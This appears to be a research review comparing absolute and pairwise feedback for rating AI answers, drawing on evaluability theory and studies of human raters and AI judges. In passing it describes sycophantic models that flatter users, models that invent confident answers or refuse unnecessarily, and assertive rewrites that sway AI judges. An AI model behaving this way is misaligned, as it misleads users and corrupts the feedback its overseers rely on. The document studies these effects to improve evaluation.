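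How easily people can evaluate a quality is therefore separate from how important it is to them. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (2024) argues that people making life-changing choices may give little weight to a value they care about very much. Conversely, Hsee and colleagues warn that people comparing options may overreact to a difference they wouldn't detect in one option alone.

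The closest precedent in the psychology literature comes from experiments in which students gave better ratings to slick lecturers with little substance than to duller ones who covered the material in depth. In a 1984 discussion quoted by Hsee and colleagues, Marsh suggested that students had seen enough lecturers to judge expressiveness in isolation but had no similar basis for judging content, and predicted that comparing lectures would make the ratings track content more closely. The optimistic case for pairwise feedback is that comparing AI answers would have the same effect.

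The argument assumes, as Hsee and colleagues state, that people know whether more or less of a quality is better. Everyone knew that 70 programs were better than 10. But a rater who sees two different boiling points for water on Everest learns only that at least one is wrong, not which one. And a rater who sees that one answer is longer still has to decide whether longer is better.

### Accuracy

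Non-experts can tell little about the accuracy of a single answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 96 people medical questions, each with one reply written by a doctor or by GPT-3, an early large language model. Physicians had already sorted the AI replies by accuracy. Participants judged the high-accuracy AI replies valid 95% of the time, the low-accuracy ones 87% and the doctors' replies 81%. Trust ratings for the two kinds of AI reply differed by only 0.2 on a five-point scale. The low-accuracy group included replies that physicians had marked "maybe" as well as wrong ones, which would have narrowed the gap, but accuracy still seems to have had only a small effect on participants' judgements.

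Fuller answers don't necessarily make errors easier to spot. In an exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions, and much of the increase came when the predictions were wrong. A possible reason comes from *Interattribute evaluation theory* (2019), which proposes that people who have no reference value for one attribute may judge it against the option's other attributes. A rater who can't check a fact might judge it by how detailed or assured the answer sounds.

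A second answer helps if it contradicts the first and the rater can work out which is right. The closest to a direct test comes from machine translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in translated news articles, both one translation at a time and two side by side. The same three translators judged a given translation in both formats. They marked more major accuracy errors in Chinese-to-English translations when they saw two side by side, but the mix of errors hardly changed for English-to-German.

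Some of the Chinese–English increase came from translators relabeling style or terminology errors as accuracy errors. But Song and colleagues also reviewed 50 passages from one system and found many accuracy errors that the translators had missed when they saw the translation alone. The translators had marked the translations separately a year earlier, so extra experience could explain part of the difference.

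These translators had the original text, so they could work out which version was wrong. That suggests comparison should help accuracy most with raters who can check a fact but wouldn't have thought to. Experts who already know the boiling point gain little from a second answer, and people who can't check it can only suspect an error. For well-known facts, an AI judge is probably like the experts, and for obscure ones it is probably like the people who can't check.

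### Completeness

Omissions are hard to notice when a description is read alone. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) gave 83 students a short description of a car that mentioned its price and three good features. Some students also saw a second car, with its price and six other good features. On a scale from −4 to +4, students rated the first car 1.29 on average when they saw it alone and 0.66 when they saw it beside the second. Those who saw it alone also tended to name the three features they had just read about as the ones that matter in a car. The second description reminded students what the first had left out, though it may also have made the first car look worse by being more impressive.

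If this carries over, omitting an important warning should hurt an answer little in absolute feedback but a good deal in pairwise feedback, provided that the other answer includes the warning. The dinnerware and ice cream experiments also suggest that, when judged alone, an answer that promises three reasons and gives three should look complete, while one that promises ten and gives eight should look unfinished, even though it contains more. Raters who see the two answers side by side can tell that the second gives more reasons.

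Expertise should narrow the difference between formats. In another of the 2003 experiments, students who knew little about bicycles thought the features they had read about were the important ones, whereas the knowledgeable students, of whom there were only 18, showed no reliable tendency to do so. In a third experiment, a full list of features gave a similar benefit without a comparison. Students who first weighed up all nine features rated a thinly described car at 0.31, while those whose list contained only the three features they had read about rated it at 1.65.

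AI judges have more trouble noticing omissions than their wide reading would suggest. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies by removing, adding or altering a fact. AI judges scored each note separately, with access to the consultation transcript. Depending on their design, the judges scored the flawed copy below the original 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed. Ties counted as half, and chance was 50%. The judges had little room to reason. They detected more omissions when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but even the best method caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones.

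Humans may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

An AI judge has difficulty evaluating completeness from a single answer, so seeing a second one should help. But the models tested in *AbsenceBench* (2025) did poorly at identifying deleted text even when they were given both the original and the edited document. Picking the more complete of two answers is easier than listing every gap, so a second answer might still help an AI judge, though less than it helps a person.

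### Length and padding

Few raters know whether 300 words is a good length for an answer about boiling water, but anyone can see which of two answers is longer. Raters may treat length as a proxy, an outward sign of something they care about more, such as thoroughness. Hsee and colleagues point out that a proxy can be easier or harder to judge than the thing it stands for. People who know the normal values can learn a lot from a cholesterol reading, while others learn almost nothing. Comparing answers should therefore strengthen whatever attitude to length the rater already has, whether that is "longer means more thorough" or "get to the point".

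Experts need length less as a proxy because they can judge the content. An AI judge's advantage is that its training on millions of texts exposed it to the usual range of lengths, much as Hsee's students learned the usual range of distortion from one sentence. In theory, the format should therefore affect how an AI judge treats length less than it affects how a person does. This assumes the judge applies what it absorbed in training when it scores a single answer, which experiments on AI judges have to establish.

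A sharper prediction is possible for padding. Weaver and Garcia found that people average the parts of an option when they see it alone and add them up when they compare it with another. Suppose the core of an answer is worth v points and the model adds n remarks worth u points each. In a comparison, the answer is worth v + nu, so every useful remark raises its value. Alone, it is worth (v + nu)/(n + 1), which is lower than v whenever u is lower than v. For example, if the correct boiling point is worth 8 points and two cooking tips are worth 2 each, the tips raise the answer's value from 8 to 12 in a comparison but lower it from 8 to 4 alone.

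Mildly useful padding should therefore help an answer in pairwise feedback and hurt it in absolute feedback. Worthless padding (u = 0) doesn't help in pairwise feedback, and harmful padding hurts in both formats. Expertise may not reduce the effect much, since even law professors showed it.

This complicates the earlier Everest example, in which the rater who saw the long, friendly, inaccurate answer gave it a 5. Averaging predicts that the rater would have marked it down for the cooking advice, while evaluability predicts that they would have missed the wrong temperature. We can't determine from the theories which effect is stronger.

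### Confidence, warmth and flattery

Unlike accuracy, confidence and warmth are qualities that raters can sense without knowing the topic. Whether an answer hedges at all or includes a kind word is nearly a yes-or-no question, so it is easy to judge from one answer alone. It is harder to judge how confident or warm the answer is. *When Is More Better?* argues that people become insensitive to amounts when they rely on feeling, when the amount is hard to evaluate and when they see one thing at a time. An answer that says "probably" once may seem as confident as one that never hedges until raters see the two side by side.

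Absolute feedback should therefore reward answers for having a confident or warm tone, and give less weight to accuracy and completeness. Pairwise feedback should be more sensitive to small differences in tone between two answers that are already fairly confident or fairly warm. As models become more alike in basic tone, this sensitivity should matter more.

The harder question about confidence is whether the tone is justified, which depends on the answer's accuracy. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that cues such as "I'm not sure" made users more likely to verify the information themselves. In a comparison, a hedge might prompt a rater to check both answers, or it might just make the hedged answer look weak. Raters who know the subject can reward an honest hedge in either format.

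People tend to enjoy flattery and often fail to recognise it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people wrote about their conversations with a sycophantic AI, which tended to take their side, or with one that did not. The two groups described the AI as objective or unbiased about equally often, in 7% and 8% of reflections. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an "objective" AI persona as less respectful and less satisfying than sycophantic ones. But the objective persona scored 81.9% on a test of how well the models kept to the truth when a user pushed back, while the most sycophantic one scored 8.7%.

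A second answer that disagrees with the user would show the rater that agreement wasn't the only option, but it might also let the rater pick the nicer answer. The want/should theory of preference reversals suggests that comparison would favour the candid answer, because people comparing options are more inclined to choose what they think they should. The effect also depends heavily on who does the rating. A paid annotator reading someone else's conversation isn't the one being complimented, and may recognise the flattery in either format. So may an AI judge, although it needs some independent basis for deciding whether the praise was deserved. A rater with relevant expertise, such as an experienced editor assessing praise for a bad poem, can tell that the praise is undeserved without seeing a more critical answer.

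### Refusal

Raters can easily recognise a refusal, but it is much harder to judge from one answer whether the refusal was warranted. In a pairwise comparison, a refusal looks unnecessary if the other answer handles the request safely and helpfully, and wise if the other answer contains instructions for making a poison. Absolute ratings should therefore depend mostly on whether the model refused, and pairwise choices on what the refusal gave up or prevented.

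That favours comparison only if the rater can assess the alternative. Models also refuse because they don't know something, and then the alternative may be an invented answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people saw invented answers as more confident than refusals, and explaining the refusal didn't reliably change that. They also didn't have more confidence in the definite answers of an AI that sometimes refused, though its refusals could have been a sign that it was more selective. A rater who can't detect the invention will see one answer that tries to help and one that doesn't, and so choose the invented answer, whereas an expert, or an AI judge that knows the fact, would choose the refusal.

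### When both answers make the same mistake

Comparison reveals only differences. If both Everest answers had given 85 °C, neither would have cast doubt on the other, and even a rater who knew the true figure could not have expressed it by choosing between them. In the Bradley-Terry loss, a mistake that costs each answer k points cancels out:

(reward of A − k) − (reward of B − k) = reward of A − reward of B.

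With absolute feedback, the rater who knew the correct figure could mark both answers down. A rater who didn't know it would miss the error in either format.

The loss of information comes from asking only for a choice. Seeing the answers together can help people treat a shared mistake the same way in both. When Song and colleagues showed translators two Chinese–English translations side by side, the translators marked the same stretch of text in 67.5% of cases where both contained the same error, compared with 26.8% when they saw the translations separately. When judging one at a time, they often penalised one translation for an error but not the other. Translations judged separately tied only 7% of the time, compared with 17% side by side.

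Shared mistakes are probably common in training, because developers often sample both answers from the same model. If that model tends to flatter or leave out a particular warning, both answers may do so. Using different models only partly solves this problem. *Compare without Despair* (2024) found that the outputs of two modern models are often so hard to tell apart that preferences between them become arbitrary.

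An AI judge can also share the mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to mark a wrong answer correct when they would have given it themselves. Adding judges from other companies may not solve this, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that an automatic check for contradictions misses shared errors that are consistent with each other.

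### Has anyone measured the evaluability of these qualities?

Apparently no one has directly measured how easy it is to evaluate each quality of an AI answer. Using Hsee's method, researchers would show raters one answer and ask how clear an idea they have of its accuracy, completeness or warmth. In *On the Evaluability of Effort*, people judge the effort of a task either alone or next to other tasks, and a larger gap between the two judgments indicates that effort is harder to evaluate. Researchers could do the same with AI answers by asking separate groups to rate the completeness of answer A alone, answer B alone, and both together.

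*JudgeProfile* (2026) covers a wide range of relevant qualities. For each of 87 attributes, AI judges said which of two answers had more of it. Because they only made comparisons, the results can't show how well a judge gauges an attribute in a single answer. For accuracy, the translation study comes closest to a direct test, since the same people looked for errors in both modes. With the clinical notes, AI judges were poor at detecting omissions when they scored one text at a time. Predictions about confidence, warmth, flattery and refusal still rest mostly on analogy.

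## Do human raters reach different verdicts in the two formats?

Human raters often reach different verdicts in the two formats. But in the first direct test on AI answers, most of the disagreements involved a tie in one format, and ordinary inconsistency between raters could explain much of the rest.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people and GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, judge short answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small early language model. The answers were judged in both formats, with absolute scores from 1 to 7. Bansal and colleagues converted the scores into implied preferences and compared these with the direct choices for 500 pairs judged by people and 42,000 judged by GPT-3.5.

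The two verdicts differed for 59.4% of the pairs rated by humans and 58% of those rated by GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction has these figures the wrong way round.) Both figures include pairs where one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The table regroups the results to separate those from pairs where the formats picked opposite winners.

| | Human raters | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same answer | 27.3% | 14.3% |
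| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Only the ratings tie | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Only the choices tie | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| The formats favour opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Only the last row contains strict reversals, about 71 of the 500 human pairs. One-sided ties make up about three quarters of the human disagreements and 85% of GPT-3.5's. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. If the ratings had been unrelated to the choices, the winners would have differed about 50% of the time.

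### Where the ties come from

Many of the ties come from how each format records a verdict. In the paper's worked examples, Bansal and colleagues average three people's ratings and round to a whole number, so averages of 4.67 and 5.33 both become 5. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, which left few whole numbers to separate them. People comparing two answers could mark them equally good or bad, but the on-screen instructions were to use that option sparingly.

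GPT-3.5 could not declare a tie when choosing between two answers, so Bansal and colleagues asked it about each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. Its choice changed with the order on 47% of pairs. GPT-3.5 was also instructed to think step by step when rating, but to print only its choice when choosing. Disagreements between its ratings and choices could therefore reflect how much it reasoned as well as which format it used.

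GPT-3.5 and Alpaca-7B are far weaker than today's models, but newer AI judges also produce many ties. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell when an answer uses a user's history appropriately. Five judges scored each answer alone from 1 to 5 and gave both answers the same score in 35.9% of pairs.

Raters may prefer one of two answers even when they give both the same score. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had annotators score two answers on the same screen and then say which they preferred. When the two answers had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. A five-point scale is too coarse to record every preference, so a preference between tied answers doesn't show that the rater's values have changed.

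### How much of the disagreement is noise?

In the human part of Bansal and colleagues' experiment, 13 people gave the ratings and a different 13 made the choices, so some of the reversals could have come from people having different opinions. To estimate how many, we need to know how often people disagree when they use the same format.

Bansal and colleagues measured this for choices. They took the majority verdict of three raters and checked it against a fourth rater's choice, giving one point for a match and half a point if only one of the two was a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Their comparison between formats gave nothing for one-sided ties, which made agreement look much lower. Scored by the same rule as the choices, it comes to

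27.3 + 13.3 + ½ × (27.5 + 17.5) = 63.1%.

By this measure, ratings agreed with choices about as well as one person's choices agreed with other people's. This comparison probably understates the effect of format. The 62.7% is agreement between one person and a group of three, while the 63.1% is agreement between two groups, which should be higher because individual quirks partly cancel out. Two groups of three using the same format might have agreed noticeably more than 63% of the time, but Bansal and colleagues don't report that figure.

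They report that the rate of disagreement barely changed (a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points) when they used different sets of three of the four raters. But noise also produces stable rates. A coin, for example, comes up heads about half the time in every batch of 500 tosses.

The answers in reversed pairs were also closer in quality. Their human ratings differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 points when both formats favoured the same answer. Bansal and colleagues suggest that raters facing two similar answers judge them by particular qualities, such as accuracy, and that these qualities differ between formats. But random errors would also reverse close pairs most often. A single rater's score typically differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points, not much less than the 1.28-point gap in the reversed pairs.

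People don't reliably agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the mismatches may have been changes to "about the same", so the share of comparisons in which people switched to the other answer could be below 32%. These estimates are also imprecise because there were only 75 comparisons.

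Scores are noisy too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of annotators scored Korean-language answers from 1 to 5 after half an hour of training, using a rubric and a reference answer. They gave the same score only 52.2% of the time. Raters can be steadier when the question is more descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of answers on several five-point scales, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in the opposite order. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. However, they weren't asked which answer they preferred, and that judgment seems to be the unstable one.

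### When noise looks like a change of mind

Even a clear change in the majority verdict doesn't prove that anyone's preferences depend on the format. Suppose 60 raters slightly prefer answer A and 40 strongly prefer answer B, whichever format they use. In the pairwise format, everyone reports their preference correctly, so A wins 60 to 40. Separate ratings are noisier. The 60 who slightly prefer A give it the higher score only 55% of the time, which makes 33 votes. The 40 who strongly prefer B make fewer mistakes and give A the higher score 10% of the time, which adds 4 votes, so A loses 37 to 63.

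Economists have faced this problem when studying gambles. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 323 experiments comparing people's choices between gambles with the values they put on each one. In most, people favoured the safer gamble more often when choosing than when naming a value. Researchers had usually taken this to mean that preferences depend on the method or that one of the methods is faulty. But even under the paper's strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the experiments were clearly incompatible with stable preferences.

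Noise did not fully explain the differences between choices and valuations. A second set of experiments collected both from the same people, which made the test more powerful. With further assumptions about the shape of the noise, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. But choosing made people more cautious in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half. Researchers could similarly miss a real effect of format on AI feedback if they looked only at overall totals instead of following the same raters across both formats.

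### What a repeat would have to show

The same raters would need to judge the same pairs twice in each format to separate noise from a real reversal. Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B, picks A with probability p when choosing between them, and scores A higher with probability q when rating each answer alone. Ignoring ties, two choices favor different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), two sets of ratings do so with probability 2q(1 − q), and a choice and a set of ratings do so with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

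If p is 0.8, two choices differ 32% of the time, as in the three-day retest. If q is 0.77, a choice and a set of ratings differ 34% of the time, which matches the human reversal rate in the 2023 experiment. These values are only illustrative, but they show that a 34% reversal rate can arise even if the rater prefers A throughout and format doesn't affect what people value.

The three probabilities are related by a simple formula:

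disagreement between formats = average disagreement within formats + (p − q)².

The format makes a difference if verdicts differ more often between formats than they do, on average, when the same format is repeated. This doesn't establish a reversal, because one format may just be noisier. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.6, the rater prefers A in both formats but reports that preference less reliably in one. A systematic reversal requires p and q to be on opposite sides of 0.5, so that the same people repeatedly choose A but repeatedly give B the higher score. O'Donoghue and colleagues use the same threshold for individuals.

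The repeats also need to be far enough apart that raters forget their first answers, because remembering them would make the raters look more consistent than they are. To support the evaluability hypothesis, comparison has to favour the answer that is better on the quality that is harder to judge. The table from Bansal and colleagues can't show this, because it labels the answers only as "response 1" and "response 2".

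*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) used part of the design needed to answer this question. Participants scored four replies to a request for advice one at a time, then ranked all four. Researchers could use such data to check whether each participant's ranking agrees with that participant's scores, though people who have just scored the replies may rank them to match.

### Separating mode from scale

The main comparison in the 2023 experiment changed both the evaluation mode (whether annotators saw answers alone or together) and the scale. Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which annotators saw two answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings differed only in mode from ratings of the same answers seen alone, but the implied preferences still disagreed for 58% of 500 pairs. They conclude that annotators attend to different qualities in the two modes. But they don't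 report how many of the disagreements were ties or how often two sets of ratings of answers seen alone would disagree, so noise could again explain much of the 58%.

Wang and colleagues changed the scale but kept the mode constant, showing annotators both answers together for scoring and for choosing. The difference between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference. This suggests the scale made little difference, but two features of the study raise the correlation. Annotators chose immediately after scoring and may have wanted to be consistent. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar preference labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart. Before this filtering, annotators agreed only moderately about which answer was better and by how much.

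Machine translation researchers have the longest experience of switching between formats. According to Song and colleagues, the field's main annual evaluation used five-point scales in 2006 and switched the next year to ranking several translations because raters agreed more when ranking. In 2016 it returned to absolute scores, from 0 to 100, which were reliable if each translation had at least 15 ratings. As the systems improved, these scores began to place excellent human translations below machine ones, and in 2021 the organisers introduced detailed error marking by experts. They mostly wanted reliable scores and gave less attention to whether a format changed how raters weighed one quality against another.

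Song and colleagues come closest to separating mode from scale with human raters. They had the same translators mark errors in translations shown alone, mark errors in translations shown side by side, and say which of two translations was better without marking errors. The table shows how often two of these methods put a pair of translated passages in the same order, counting ties.

| What changed | Chinese–English | English–German |
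|---|---|---|
| Mode only (errors marked alone or side by side) | 62.3% | 64.6% |
| Scale only (side by side, errors marked or a preference stated) | 62.6% | 62.9% |
| Both | 56.8% | 54.0% |

Changing both produced more disagreement than changing either one alone, so the mode may not explain the whole gap between ratings and choices. These figures also include noise, since the translators did not repeat any method, and the difference in tie rates between separate and side-by-side judging.

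The two formats produced different verdicts on individual passages, but these differences mostly cancelled out across whole translation systems. Song and colleagues compared ten pairs of systems, and the same system came out ahead in every pair whether translators marked errors in one translation at a time or in two side by side. When translators instead chose which translation they preferred, one of the ten results changed, and that difference was small enough to be chance. A developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better may therefore get the same answer from either format. But reward models learn from verdicts on individual answers, which differed more between the formats.

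### Which qualities drove the reversals?

According to the 2023 paper's abstract, people rate denser answers higher but prefer more accurate ones when comparing answers. This difference would support the evaluability hypothesis if accuracy is harder to judge when an answer is seen alone, but the paper's examples don't confirm it.

In one example, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about peeling, with two characters each named once. Neither answer included a blank. One was a short question about who peels oranges better, and the other was a longer story that gave away its own answer. Two of the three people who compared them chose the longer one, and one of them called the short one "kind of boring". The people who rated each answer on its own gave the short one a 4 and the long one a 2, because the long one broke the rules about length and names. Bansal and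 colleagues describe this as a case where people favoured the denser answer when comparing and penalised it when rating, the reverse of the pattern they report in their abstract.

In a similar example, the question was what the video game series Age of Empires is. One answer summarised the text supplied with the question, and the other copied it nearly word for word until it ran out of space. All three people who compared the answers chose the copy because it had more detail. Those who saw each answer on its own gave the summary a 5 and the copy a 4, and one complained that the copy only repeated the input.

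This second case fits the adding-and-averaging effect, in which extra detail helps an answer only in a comparison. The peeling case fits less well because the extra text broke the instructions and should have counted against the answer in both formats.

The third reversal in the paper is too close to interpret. The ratings averaged 6.0 and 6.67, rounded to 6 and 7, but raters chose the lower-rated response by two votes to one, so a single different vote would have removed the reversal.

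Bansal and colleagues asked raters to explain their verdicts for only 50 pairs and printed six of these, so the examples can't show how often density or accuracy mattered. None of the six shows raters preferring the more accurate answer when comparing but scoring the denser one higher when rating each alone. In one example, raters in both formats caught an answer that named a fictitious footballer as Manchester United's record goalscorer. All three people who saw that answer alone gave it a 1. The correct name was easy to look up, and one of the people who compared the pair evidently did so.

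Length, the simplest measure related to density, had no visible overall effect in either format. The answers people chose and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words. Answers rated 7 averaged 48.3 words, and those rated 3 averaged 49.7. All the answers were short and came from one model, so raters had less variation to respond to than they would in today's long replies.

### Confident answers

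A confident tone can make people overlook mistakes. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models answer the same kinds of request either authoritatively or cautiously, and didn't tell the raters. One group of online workers scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error. The researchers themselves carefully checked 300 answers for each kind of error.

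The workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, though the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, but this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

Hosking and colleagues showed the workers two answers at a time, each from a different model, and had them give each an absolute score. They based this on RankME, a 2018 study that found raters agreed best when they saw several outputs and gave each an absolute score. Assertiveness therefore biased raters even when they could see a second answer. The experiment can't show whether the bias would be stronger if raters saw each answer alone, as theory suggests, or weaker if they only had to choose between two.

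The results fit the idea that refusals are easier to recognise than factual errors. Workers agreed closely about whether an answer was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less about whether it contained a factual error (0.64). A refusal also lowered the overall score much more than a factual error did. Hosking and colleagues point out that checking facts takes considerably more effort. Showing workers a second answer evidently didn't remove that difficulty, perhaps because it rarely showed them which facts to check.

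### Equal ratings, unequal choices

Asking people to choose can also reveal a preference that doesn't show up in their separate ratings. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked 106 disabled people to assess two sets of comments on a short story. Each set pointed out language that demeans disabled people, explained the problem and suggested a correction. GPT-4o wrote one set, and the other was compiled from comments by disabled people. Participants thought AI had written both.

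Participants went through one set of comments and then the other, rating their agreement with the comments on each sentence. Average agreement was 72.3% for both sets. Afterwards, 43.9% said they preferred the AI's set overall, 23.4% preferred the human set, and the rest had no preference. Those who preferred the AI's comments mentioned their consistency and accessible style.

The ratings were level, so the final choice didn't reverse them. The question also changed along with the format, so this isn't a clean test of format. Participants mostly rated whether each comment was right, but their final choice was between whole sets, including an analysis of the story that the AI had laid out in neat bullet points. They could agree equally with both sets and still find one easier to read. If the sentence ratings had also covered clarity and style, the AI's advantage might have appeared there too.

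## Do AI judges reach different verdicts in the two formats?

AI judges also reach different verdicts in the two formats. A confident or elaborate style usually sways them more when they compare two answers than when they score each one alone. Several researchers have therefore concluded that scoring is more robust. But some of that robustness comes from tied scores, and on ordinary pairs of answers, comparisons match human judgments better than scores do.

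AI judges are easier to test than people, because researchers can repeat a question as often as the budget allows.

### Rewriting the losing answer

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured how much an irrelevant change in style affects pairwise and absolute verdicts. They started with pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions that six chatbots from 2023 had answered, and recorded which answer each AI judge preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer in one of three styles, with instructions to keep the facts, including any mistakes, unchanged. The assertive rewrites sounded authoritative and certain, the "prolix" ones used dense, technical language, and the "sycophantic" ones were extremely polite and encouraging. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

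The judges were four open-weight models, two small and two large. In the absolute format, a judge scored one answer at a time from 1 to 7. In the pairwise format, it read both answers and picked one or declared a tie. Tripathi and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the judge's verdicts.

They also built a second dataset in which a tie was the right verdict. Each of its 400 questions came with three formatting rules that a simple program can check, such as the number of paragraphs or the keywords to include. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all three rules and then restyled those answers. They prompted the judges to consider only the formatting rules.

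| Judge | MT-Bench verdicts flipped: comparing | MT-Bench verdicts flipped: scoring | Equal answers tied: comparing | Equal answers tied: scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

Restyling the losing answer flipped about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of verdicts based on absolute scores. Larger judges did no better than smaller ones. In pairwise comparisons, the judges hardly ever declared a tie, even though they could and the two answers were equally good by the only criterion that mattered.

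In a third test, one answer was actually better, because it followed all the formatting rules while the other broke one, two or three of them. When the answers were plainly written, the two large judges mostly picked the right one in both formats, especially when the other had broken several rules. When the flawed answer also sounded assertive, accuracy fell sharply in comparisons, mainly where that answer had broken only one or two rules, but barely changed when the judges scored each answer separately.

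This matters for rankings of AI models, many of which rely on comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and had the judges rank all six again. The three climbed steeply in the ranking based on comparisons but moved less in the ranking based on scores.

### Trick pairs and ordinary pairs

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared the formats on pairs of answers where people had already decided which was better. One set, LLMBar-Adversarial, has 319 trick pairs where one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but doesn't follow it. In one pair, the instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and the other lists nine uses, including self-driving cars and fraud detection. The vacuum cleaner answer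 is better because the instruction asked for one example, but GPT-3.5 picked the list for its breadth.

The other two sets, MT-Bench and the chat portion of RewardBench (a benchmark for reward models), contain ordinary answers. The human verdicts include ties in the MT-Bench set but not in the RewardBench set. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict.

| Judge | Trick pairs: comparing | Trick pairs: scoring | MT-Bench: comparing | MT-Bench: scoring | RewardBench chat: comparing | RewardBench chat: scoring |
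|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 52.4% | 60.7% | 51.6% | 88.0% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 61.7% | 96.1% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 82.8% | 67.9% | 54.6% | 95.8% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 87.8% | 69.4% | 52.3% | 93.9% | 90.2% |

Scoring won on the trick pairs with every judge, and comparing won on the ordinary pairs with every judge. On the trick pairs, scoring's lead shrank from 16 points with GPT-3.5 to 10 with GPT-4o mini, 5 with GPT-4 and 2 with GPT-4o. Comparing's lead on RewardBench also shrank, from 12 points with GPT-3.5 to under 4 with GPT-4o. (Jeong and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1, but they print two different figures for its comparisons, 48.6% and 61.4%, and the second is identical to its result from scoring.)

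When comparing answers, GPT-3.5 got only 36% of the trick pairs right. Random guessing would get 50%, so it favoured the wrong answer. Scoring removed this bias but didn't make GPT-3.5 a competent judge, since it still got only 52% right.

Jeong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong verdict. In 64 of them, GPT-3.5 had correctly described the flaw in the answer it chose. Asking judges to write an explanation before comparing also failed to help in the main experiment, where GPT-4o's accuracy on the trick pairs fell from 85.9% to 83.1%. Having a judge assess each answer separately before comparing them, a method that Jeong and colleagues call PREPAIR, did help.

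### Is scoring really more robust?

A coarse scale can hide a bias. Suppose a judge's underlying scores are 5.3 for the winning answer and 4.8 for the losing one, and that rewriting the losing answer in an assertive tone adds 0.6 to its score in either format. In a comparison, the rewrite lifts the loser to 5.4 and the verdict flips. If the judge has to report whole numbers, both answers get a 5 before and after the rewrite, so the scores don't show the bias even though it is just as large.

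Tripathi and colleagues tried to avoid ties by averaging the seven possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Such averages should rarely be identical, but 85% to 93% of the equal answers still tied. Either the scores were rounded somewhere or most of them were at the top of the scale. The latter is quite possible, because the answers followed every rule and a perfect score leaves no room for a bonus. A tie after the rewrite also doesn't count as a flip. To find out whether tone affects judges more in one format, researchers would need to report how far each rewrite moved the scores and the choice probabilities, not just how often the winner changed.

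Some of the flips may come from rewriting itself, whatever the style. In comparisons, the assertive, prolix and sycophantic rewrites flipped 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9% of verdicts, and three such different styles would be unlikely to sway the judges equally. Perhaps o3-mini, a much stronger writer than most of the 2023 chatbots, improved the prose each time. A rewrite in no particular style would have shown how many verdicts flip for that reason alone.

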